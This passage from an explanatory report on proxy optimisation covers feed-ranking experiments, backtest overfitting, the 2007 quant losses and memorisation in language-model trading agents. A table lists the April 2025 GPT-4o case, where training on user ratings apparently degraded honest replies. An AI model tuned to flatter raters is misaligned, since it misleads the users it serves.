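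Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely conceded the point about replies. In a post quoted by 404 Media (2026), he wrote that the prediction of replies had contributed most to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger. X had then given that prediction fifteen times more weight for posts by friends, which Bier claimed had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His claim is not an independent measurement, but the reasoning is plausible, since a reply to a friend is usually part of a conversation and so is a better sign of interest than a reply to a stranger. Because of this change, the February 2023 audit describes an algorithm that X no longer uses.

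### Whether people want what they engage with

Users in the audit wanted the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the newest tweets, but among political tweets they preferred the newest. The overall difference is equivalent to about one tweet in a hundred changing from unwanted to wanted, and the political difference to about three in a hundred changing from wanted to unwanted. If the political tweets pulled the average down, users probably preferred the algorithm's other choices to the newest tweets. When asked whether they wanted the political tweets it chose, users still answered "yes" more often than "no".

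Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. But overall satisfaction barely changed, and satisfaction with political tweets fell. Independent noise in the engagement scores would not cause that fall, so the errors seem to favour political tweets that people don't want, unless the tweets from strangers explain the result.

The researchers also tested what a feed based on users' stated preferences would look like. From each user's roughly twenty tweets, they kept the ten that the user most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. Users were bound to like this selection better, because their own ratings had produced it, but it also contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political groups than the algorithm's feed.

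But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Nearly all the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on what readers say they want may therefore show them fewer challenges to their views, including justified ones. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly from their feelings after reading the tweets the algorithm chose.

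This cost may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell a lot and agreeable content did not increase. The engagement algorithm had also picked about half of the tweets in the pool. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find civil ones from political opponents that users would welcome. Getting the ratings would be difficult, since users rarely answer surveys about what they see.

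None of this measures accuracy, because nobody checked whether the tweets were true, and a reader may want to see a false one. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) came closer by comparing high- and low-quality sources in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a small study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first spent a minute clicking and scrolling as usual through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave clearly more coins to high-quality sources, but they engaged with low-quality sources about as readily as with high-quality ones.

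Kim and colleagues interviewed participants, who each chose one of three fictional users, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist, and built an ideal feed for that person from a pool of fifteen posts. The researchers compared these feeds with the same posts ranked by the engagement they had received on Facebook. Sources near the top of the participants' feeds were much more credible than those near the top of the engagement ranking, according to NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which rate news outlets. The participants' orderings also resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did.

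The study's design favours this result. Participants were choosing for somebody else while an interviewer watched, which encourages responsible answers. The comparison feed was a single ordering of fifteen posts. Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who showed a gap between the two kinds of preference. They counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality content in the mock feed and then gave that type of content one coin or none. With ten coins and eight posts, a person who spread the coins as evenly as possible would give most posts one coin, so this test can count indifference as rejection.

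The study is decent evidence that young people think credible sources belong in a good feed, but much weaker evidence about what they would choose for themselves. The participants' feeds contained about as wide a political mix as the engagement ranking, unlike the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit. But Kim and colleagues had deliberately balanced the pool politically, and someone designing a feed for a stranger may be more even-handed than a reader rating tweets.

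### Untrustworthy sources and traditional news

In the Twitter audit, engagement ranking showed users more anger and hostility than a feed of the newest tweets did. But in an experiment around the 2020 US election, the platforms' normal algorithms did better on source quality than feeds that showed the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues ran the experiment with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and published the results in *Science* in 2023. They studied more than 20,000 consenting users of each platform for three months, keeping some on the normal algorithm and showing others the newest posts first.

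People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, although they saw less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes did not change significantly. Judged by exposure to untrustworthy sources, the commercially tuned feed was better for accuracy than no ranking, even though it was also more engaging.

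The result depends on how Facebook's normal algorithm ranked posts during the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to the ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the comparison group's feeds, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

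The comparison still holds for those weeks, but the objection makes it unsafe to generalise to normal times. Even Facebook's ordinary algorithm didn't rank purely by engagement, since it also demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false. The experiment can't separate the effect of optimising for engagement from the effect of these corrections. The emergency changes do suggest that a company can reduce misinformation by changing its ranking.

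In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first hundred posts that each of several hundred X users would see with and without the algorithm. They found that the algorithm showed far fewer posts from news organisations.

| Content of the feed | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
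| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |

Replacing news outlets with activists probably reduces accuracy on average, because news organisations usually have editors and correct their errors. But Gauthier and colleagues classified accounts by type and did not check whether the posts were accurate, which can't be inferred from account type alone.

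The reason for the fall in news is also uncertain. News posts may attract little engagement, or the company may have demoted them for other reasons. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects can depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Only the company's staff could measure how much of the fall comes from optimising for engagement, by ranking the same posts with and without each part of the algorithm.

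### Opinions after turning the algorithm on or off

The 2020 experiment removed the algorithm for people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues did this too, but they also introduced it to people who had been using the chronological feed. They paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

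Among the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and expressed more conservative opinions. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. They were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% compared with 33.4%). On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and *affective polarisation*, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, did not change.

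Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimate on the same index was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. This estimate is precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 in the opposite direction, so the smaller effect isn't just a result of too few participants.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to people following conservative activists whose posts the algorithm showed them. If these people had then gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Because people still follow the accounts an algorithm led them to after they turn it off, the null result from Facebook and Instagram is weak evidence that their algorithms had never influenced anyone. In the simulations described earlier, recommenders likewise changed users, and those changes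 became part of the baseline in later data.

Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed differ from the rest in ways that make them react differently. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but acknowledge that they can't adjust for personality. A cleaner test would give the algorithm to randomly chosen new users for some months, then remove it for half of them, and compare both groups with new users who never had it.

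The results show that a feed can change people's opinions, but not that it gives them false beliefs. There is no correct answer to whether inflation matters more than health care, and the survey did not test what participants knew about the war or the investigations. A claim that the algorithm misinformed them would need evidence that the posts that persuaded them were misleading.

### Re-ranking for something other than engagement

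Outside researchers can also test rankings that no platform offers. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder X's feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers classed posts with at least four of these features as polarising, and such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2025 under a different title.

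Each of the 1,256 participants took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, with their feed unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, the extension then moved polarising posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added such posts, which raised exposure by 23%. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The true effect of reducing exposure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the reduced feed, but these differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

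Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement and conclude that any effect is probably small, but their data don't rule out a large one. Participants shown fewer polarising posts reshared 0.46% of posts, 38% less than the comparison group's 0.74%. Those shown more polarising posts reshared 1.07%, about twice their comparison group's 0.52%. Likes also fell with fewer polarising posts and rose with more. A company that depends on engagement would want a larger test before concluding that showing fewer polarising posts doesn't reduce it.

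Another study found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that polarising political posts did not get more than moderate ones. An engagement ranker might therefore spread hostility mainly by showing more politics. But in the Twitter audit, the political tweets the algorithm selected were also much angrier than the newest political tweets, which suggests that the amount of politics isn't the only factor. The studies used different definitions and took place more than a year apart, so both findings may be correct.

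These results can be reconciled with the 2020 experiment, though an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre treats them as a direct challenge to it. A chronological feed changes many things at once, removing some hostile posts but adding more politics and worse sources, and the effects may cancel. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content. It is quite possible that removing a platform's algorithm does not reduce polarisation, while a different algorithm reduces it a little.

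Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives for much longer in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five rankings, which changed Facebook, Reddit and X together on desktop computers from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also demoted insults and outrage. Two others substituted posts that challenge political stereotypes or that both Republicans and Democrats would value, according to a language model. The last added news from 95 credible outlets on subjects that interested the user, up to 15% of the feed.

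Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings, or 1.5 degrees on the gap between feelings towards the two parties. This is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found, and the estimate for each ranking was a reduction. But the average effect was only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Many participants also dropped out of the surveys, and the last one received 3,739 responses.

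When the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reordered posts in social media feeds, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The team's announcement is titled *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which fits the result on X better than the results on Facebook and Reddit. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms don't always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. If outsiders can increase time spent on X by reordering its posts, X's own ranking was not maximising it. X's algorithm predicts a weighted mixture of actions, and time spent is itself only a proxy for revenue.

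Across the five rankings, user satisfaction fell slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of people's experiences on the platforms. The drop was largest with added news (0.068) and with posts that challenged stereotypes (0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people dislike having their expectations contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones that users valued. A platform that targeted user satisfaction instead of engagement might therefore reject a ranking that makes people less hostile.

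The most important result for accuracy is that news knowledge did not measurably improve, even among people whose feeds gained credible news. People may scroll past the posts or, during an election, already know the news from elsewhere. The experiment also did not change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. Credible sources are only a proxy for informed readers, so an operator who ranks for them can't assume that readers will learn more.

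All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand users out of many millions, so people had no reason to change what they posted. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform changed its ranking, because journalists, politicians and other prominent users would adapt to it. That might happen, but people could also learn to write posts that the classifier rates as compassionate or credible without being either, just as they learn to write for clicks. The classifier's ratings would then become a worse proxy for those qualities. An experiment on individual readers can't show which effect would be larger.

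### What each study measured

In the table, hostility includes hostile posts and dislike of the other party. A dash means the outcome was not among the study's main ones.

| Study | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Hostility | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* | – | Algorithm slightly better overall, worse for political tweets | Higher with the algorithm | – |
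| Guess and colleagues | More untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed; no change in political knowledge | – | Less incivility in Facebook's chronological feed; no change in polarisation | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Fewer posts from news outlets with the algorithm; truth not checked | No change in wellbeing | No change in polarisation | More conservative after turning the algorithm on |
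| Piccardi and colleagues | – | Less anger and sadness while reading the reduced feed | Lower with fewer polarising posts | – |
| Stray and colleagues | No change in news knowledge | Slightly worse with the new rankings | Slightly lower polarisation | No change in support for partisan violence |
| Kim and colleagues | More credible sources in the participants' feeds | Participants preferred their own feeds | – | – |
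| Robertson and colleagues | – | – | Negative words in headlines, not hostility as such | – |

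## Trading results in real markets

A firm that trades with an AI system usually chooses its strategy by backtest, which makes past profit a proxy for future profit. The more strategies the firm tests, the less it can trust the best result. Once it starts trading, it soon learns whether the system makes money, unlike a media platform, which may never learn whether its posts are true.

### The best of a hundred backtests

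Suppose a firm tests 100 trading rules on five years of prices, and none of them can predict returns. The firm ranks them by annual Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Every rule's true Sharpe ratio is 0, but a ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T, which is 0.45 for five years. The highest of 100 independent draws lies about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the best rule will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. If its returns have an annual standard deviation of 10%, it appears to earn 11 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, although its expected future advantage is zero before trading costs.

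This is the extreme case of regressional Goodhart, because the whole score is noise. Real rules may differ a little in skill. If their true Sharpe ratios are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of true skill is 0.04 and the variance of the noise is 0.2, so only a sixth of any score is skill on average. The best of 100 backtests would then show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2, but the rule would deliver about 0.2. A firm that borrows money expecting 1.2 could go bankrupt.

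*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number of versions of a strategy is enough to produce an impressive backtest. It adds that analysts and academics rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors can't judge how much of a result is luck.

Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014 called the *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) sets out in two steps. The first calculates the Sharpe ratio that the best of N unskilled strategies would be expected to show:

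SR₀ = √V · [(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

Here V is the variance of a measured Sharpe ratio, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. For 100 tries, the expression in square brackets is 2.53, which gives a bar of 1.13 in the example. The second step compares the strategy's Sharpe ratio SR with this bar:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃·SR + ¼(g₄ − 1)·SR²) )

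Here T is the number of returns, for example one per trading day, and SR and SR₀ are measured per period. The skewness g₃ and kurtosis g₄ describe the shape of the return distribution. A strategy that makes many small gains and a few large losses has negative skewness, which increases the denominator and makes a high Sharpe ratio less convincing.

A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns would be nearly conclusive evidence of skill if the firm had tried only one rule. If the rule is the best of 100, the deflated ratio is about 79%. This means that a rule whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the expected best result from 100 unskilled rules would score below 1.5 in 79% of tests, not that the rule has a 79% chance of being skilled. The evidence is stronger than the deflated ratio suggests, because the best of 100 unskilled rules would reach 1.5 in only about 4% of searches. The formula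 uses the sampling error of a single Sharpe ratio, but the best of 100 varies less from one search to the next.

The correction can be severe when the test period is short. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* recorded 545 trials and had 139 days of test data, which set the threshold at a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year. None of its portfolios came near that. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) chose the best of 901 versions of a strategy that bets on the price gap between PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares. That version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated ratio of 0.423. A deflated ratio below 0.5 means the chosen version did worse than the expected best of 901 unskilled strategies.

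Counting the trials is the difficult part. Hundreds of settings of one rule on the same two shares are far from independent, so treating them as independent sets the threshold too high. One answer is to use the observed spread of the trials' Sharpe ratios for V, because near-copies produce similar results and a small spread. Leaving out trials sets the threshold too low. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) studies language models that write and revise trading strategies, which makes further trials easy. Its system automatically records every distinct strategy it tests, including each revision, and takes N and V from that record instead of an author's estimate. Even a complete record leaves out what other people had already tried on the same prices.

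A longer backtest also helps. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) gives an approximate minimum length of 2·ln N/S² years to keep the expected Sharpe ratio of the best of N unskilled strategies from exceeding S. For 100 strategies and a ratio of 1, this is about nine years. The approximation is cautious, and the exact figure is closer to six. But a longer backtest relies on older prices, from a market that may have worked differently.

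### How well backtests predict

Researchers at Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested trading algorithms, compared the backtests of 888 strategies from the site with their later performance in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016). According to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, the backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016. Individual backtest measures explained only 1–2% of the variation in later results, and strategies with higher annual returns in the backtest tended to have lower returns afterwards.

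Eight months of trading is too short a period to show that backtests are worthless. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from eight months of returns has a standard error of about 1.2. Suppose the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference that would be valuable to an investor. Five-year backtests would then explain just under 2% of the variation in the later results, much as Wiecki and colleagues found. If the standard deviation were 0.5, backtests would explain about 8%. The study is therefore good evidence against large, lasting differences in skill but weak evidence against small ones. All the strategies also traded in the same eight months, so the negative correlation in returns may reflect a kind of bet that happened to do badly then.

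### When other traders copy a signal

A trading strategy can stop making money because it never really worked or because rivals have started using it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used the delay between research and publication to separate these explanations. For each of 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict share returns, they compared returns in the original study's data, after those data ended but before publication, and after publication.

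Returns were 26% lower in the middle period, between the end of the original study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. A signal that earned 1% a month in the original study would therefore earn 0.74% in the middle period and 0.42% after publication. Luck in the original data should already have disappeared in the middle period, so McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to people who read the research and traded on it. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck because some investors may have known the results before publication, and their trading would have lowered returns in the middle period too.

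The split between statistical bias and trading is less certain than it appears from these figures. McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 variables, estimated the decline from statistical bias at about 10%, which was not significantly different from zero, and the total decline after publication at about 35%. Adding variables and revising the analysis more than doubled the estimate for statistical bias. But both versions attribute more of the decline to trading than to statistical bias.

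Returns fell most after publication for the signals that had the highest returns in the original studies. This could be because the highest returns were the luckiest or because they attracted the most copying. Returns on published signals also became more correlated with those on other published signals, according to a 2013 conference abstract of the paper. This is better evidence of copying, because investors who buy and sell on several signals at once would make the returns move together, which the absence of luck would not explain.

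In the terms used earlier, the copying is adversarial Goodhart, although the copiers need not intend any harm. When traders buy shares that a signal identifies as cheap, they push the price up and closer to the share's fundamental value, as McLean told Fortune (2012). Funds that use the signal then make less profit from it, but the public benefits because prices become more informative.

### The quantitative losses of August 2007

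Copying also leaves many funds holding the same shares. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds suffered record losses. They mostly bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. One Highbridge fund had lost 18% by 8 August and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week, according to press reports quoted in a later paper by the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo.

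The funds did not disclose their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better:

weight of share i = −(yesterday's return on share i − average return)/N

where N is the number of shares. The strategy profits when yesterday's price moves partly reverse. Before trading costs, its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to growing competition, better technology and calmer markets, among other causes.

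Funds could make up for lower returns by borrowing. In 1998, each dollar of capital supported one dollar of purchases and one dollar of bets against shares. Earning the same return in 2006 would have required almost four dollars of each. The table gives the strategy's returns at both levels of borrowing.

| Day in August 2007 | One dollar on each side | Four dollars on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
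| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund with the heavier borrowing would have lost a quarter of its money in three days. It would have ended the four days about 7% down if it had kept all its positions on Friday, but selling everything on Thursday evening would have made the 25% loss permanent.

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, possibly to cover losses on mortgage investments. Their selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and their buying to close short positions raised the prices of shares that those funds had bet against. The similar funds lost money and sold too, which caused further losses. The funds' positions overlapped because they had searched the same historical data for patterns, and many used the same commercial software to measure risk.

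The rebound is the best evidence for this account. If the strategies had stopped working, there would have been no reason for prices to move back on Friday. Noise in the original backtests also would not explain why so many funds lost money on the same days. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August, so a general fall in shares could not have started the losses.

The losses fit extremal Goodhart. Buying the previous day's losers had made money when the sellers were ordinary investors whose orders soon ended, but it lost money when the sellers were funds with the same positions, because their sales continued for days. Even a careful firm that tested the strategy against the last great crisis could easily have missed the danger. In August 1998, when a Russian default caused huge losses at funds that traded bonds, the simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress, but far less money followed such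 strategies then.

The funds also helped create the new conditions by pursuing profit. Each fund borrowed more to maintain its returns, which made a given loss more likely to force a sale. A fund can't detect this risk from a backtest because the test leaves out what rivals with similar backtests will do.

Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative and based on indirect evidence. In a second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), they used records of about 805 million trades and revised the timing of the selling. Portfolios of shares that were cheap relative to earnings, cash flow or book value had been declining since July, which suggests that the selling began then. From 8 August, traders who normally buy from hurried sellers and resell later seem to have withdrawn, so each sale moved prices further. The selling probably continued until the end of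 the year. The second paper still relies on simulated portfolios, but it makes it less likely that a single sudden sale explains the whole episode.

### False orders

A rival can also distort a signal deliberately. Based on the CFTC's figures for Navinder Sarao's case, described earlier, if genuine buy and sell orders were equal, his false orders would have raised the sell side's share of the order book from 50% to between 56% and 58%. A program that had learned to sell whenever this share passed 55% would have sold, even though no new genuine seller had appeared.

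A trading program could rely on completed trades instead, which cost more to fake, but it would then notice real changes in demand later.

Sarao's case doesn't show how much money other programs lost by reacting to the false orders. Researchers could estimate this by comparing how well the order book predicted prices when his program was active and at similar times when it was not.

### Language models that remember past prices

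Language models add another problem to backtests. The internet text used to train a model may include what happened to a share in 2021, so when a developer tests the model on 2021 prices, it can score well by reproducing that information. Correcting for the number of tries doesn't help, because the high score comes from the training data rather than luck.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024. The market rose 13–14% in both periods. In the 2024 period, the agents' returns were 50–72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51–62% lower than in the 2021 period.

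Li and colleagues write that returns fall to "a statistical zero", but in their figures the agents kept between about a quarter and a half of their returns. The comparison uses only one pair of periods. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4, so any one agent's decline could be due to chance. All five declined, but they used the same language model and traded the same group of shares, so their results are not independent. The agents' developers may also have tuned them on data from around the earlier period, in which case part of the decline is ordinary regressional Goodhart.

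In one of two more direct tests, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 about 2,000 past market events, such as the closing price of Nvidia shares on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of news. A price answer earned full marks only if it was within 1% of the true figure, which is very hard to achieve without having seen that figure.

The researchers also fine-tuned two small open models on data about 30 large American companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which the training data covered. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data outside the training set, it fell by 22% and 18% relative to its earlier level. Because the researchers changed the training data themselves, the experiment shows that training on past events can raise a test score while making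 new predictions worse. This is causal Goodhart, because a profitable backtest used to be some evidence of foresight, but the training raised the score without improving the models' ability to predict.

A third test is harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues altered the news, prices or company figures given to the agents, 69–82% of the predictions stayed the same. They take this as a sign that the agents relied on memory, but an agent that always recommends buying would also make the same predictions after the changes. The result would be more informative if they had shown how often a competent trader with no memory of the period would have changed its predictions.

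As a remedy, they have the language model write a trading rule as code instead of making each decision, and they test the rule on altered market data. They report a Sharpe ratio on new data 1.4 times that of the best rival. The code can't look up prices the model memorised, but the model could still write a rule that favours the kinds of company that did well in its training data.

### Accuracy and profit in live forecasts

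The safest way to avoid leakage is to test a model on events that haven't happened yet, but evidence then accumulates slowly. Suppose six models trade for a month, one with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and the others with no skill. If their results are independent, the skilled model will have the highest Sharpe ratio about 23% of the time, compared with 17% if it had no skill either. Even against one unskilled rival, the skilled model would need more than five years to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead. A contest lasting a few weeks can expose a model that trades recklessly or can't follow the rules, but luck mostly determines who wins.

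Betting on many separate events provides more evidence in the same time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, which tests language models on live questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. The results cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, 76% of them in sport. Every model received the same news and current market prices, then gave a probability for each possible outcome.

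Yang and colleagues scored these forecasts for accuracy, using the Brier score (lower is better), and for profit. To measure profit, they simulated a trader who bet one dollar on every outcome, for or against, choosing the side that looked like better value based on the model's forecast. The average return is the amount the trader got back per dollar, so 1 means breaking even. The table shows some of the 23 models, including different settings of the same model, with 95% margins of error for the returns.

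| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank by accuracy | Average return | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 6 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 4 | 0.959 ± 0.109 | 5 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 5 | 0.864 ± 0.052 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 9 | 0.982 ± 0.093 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 15 | 0.970 ± 0.104 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 19 | 0.805 ± 0.040 | 23 |
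| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 23 | 0.884 ± 0.058 | 13 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | – | 0.899 ± 0.043 | – |

Across all 23 models, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.15. DeepSeek-R1's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to every question, yet it lost less money than Grok-4, one of the most accurate models. As explained earlier, this is to be expected when the size of the bet is fixed and profit depends on being on the right side of the price.

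But much of the disagreement may be noise. The models' average returns have a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the reported margins of error imply that chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 0.037. The second figure may overstate the noise in comparisons between models, because they bet on many of the same events. With 23 models, a true correlation between accuracy and profit of about −0.3 to 0.5 would be consistent with the data. Accuracy was a poor guide to profit in this sample, but the results can't show that the two are unrelated.

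The five models with the highest returns are all among the seven with the widest margins of error. Models earned little or nothing on most events and a great deal on a few bets, so some lucky long shots could put a model at the top. A company that picked the most profitable model would probably be selecting largely for luck, as it would by picking the best of many backtests. The Brier scores are much more precise. GPT-5 beat Llama 4 Scout by 0.035, several times the margin of error of either score.

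The two money-based measures also give different rankings. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average return but ranked fourteenth by Sharpe ratio in a list of 24 that includes the market prices.

No model broke even on average, although a few of the margins of error include breaking even. Following the market's prices returned 90 cents per dollar bet. If prices were accurate and betting were free, any strategy would get back a dollar on average, so the shortfall must come from some mixture of trading costs, mispricing and bad luck. The betting rule made it harder to break even because it required a bet on every outcome, even when the model almost agreed with the price and a real trader could have chosen not to bet.

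The best models were about as accurate as the market, but part of their accuracy came from seeing its prices. Yang and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the market when the event was far off, while the market did better in the last hours, as news arrived. For this reason, the main results leave out forecasts from the last three hours. Developers have since released stronger models, so the order in the table is out of date. Whether newer models can make money from such bets remains to be tested.

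## Case reports from companies that changed or misjudged a target

When a company changes what its system optimises, the new target applies to the whole product, and creators, users and sellers have time to adapt. Short experiments on a few thousand people don't capture this. But when everyone gets the change at once, there is no comparison group, so a before-and-after report can't separate its effect from whatever else happened that year. Companies run A/B tests that would provide a comparison, but they choose which results to publish. They also tend to explain failures the public has already noticed, so these cases can't show how often optimisation goes wrong.

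| Case | Goal | Proxy | Who described the problem | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, until 2012 | Videos that viewers value | Clicks | The company | Causal, with creators as adversaries |
| Facebook, from 2018 | Meaningful contact between people | Weighted comments, reactions and shares | Company staff, in leaked documents | Causal, with publishers as adversaries |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Useful and honest replies | Users' ratings, among other rewards | The company and the press | Causal |
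| Chatbot leaderboards | Knowing which chatbot is better | Votes between two replies | Outside researchers | Regressional and adversarial |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Profit on resold homes | Number of homes bought | The company, the press and investors, who disagree | Regressional or causal |

### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

In early 2011 YouTube's engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks on recommended videos. Views surged, but viewers often hopped from one video to the next without finishing any, according to Business Insider. In a 2021 post for YouTube, Cristos Goodrow, who ran the recommendation system, describes somebody looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on a promising title and gets a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next video is the same. Under YouTube's measure at the time, a viewer who tried three wrong videos before finding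 the right one counted four times as much as a viewer who found it at once.

In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced that time watched would become the leading signal, though clicks would still count. A later YouTube post described the target more exactly as the time a viewer spends on the site, including on the videos that follow the suggested one. Goodrow writes that views immediately fell by 20%, while the 2012 post reports that total viewing time immediately rose. If both describe the same change, the average view became at least 25% longer.

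YouTube was evidently willing to let its old metric fall. But the rise in viewing time doesn't show that viewers were better off, because the system now optimised for it. The 2012 post also listed three reasons for wanting more viewing time: viewers were happier, creators had more engaged audiences, and partners could earn more.

The failure of clicks as a target was causal, because a misleading thumbnail attracts clicks without improving the video, and also adversarial, because creators chose the thumbnails. Creators began adapting to watch time within months. Some shortened their videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end, while others lengthened them to collect more minutes of watch time. YouTube told them that neither trick would reliably work, because the system counted the whole viewing session.

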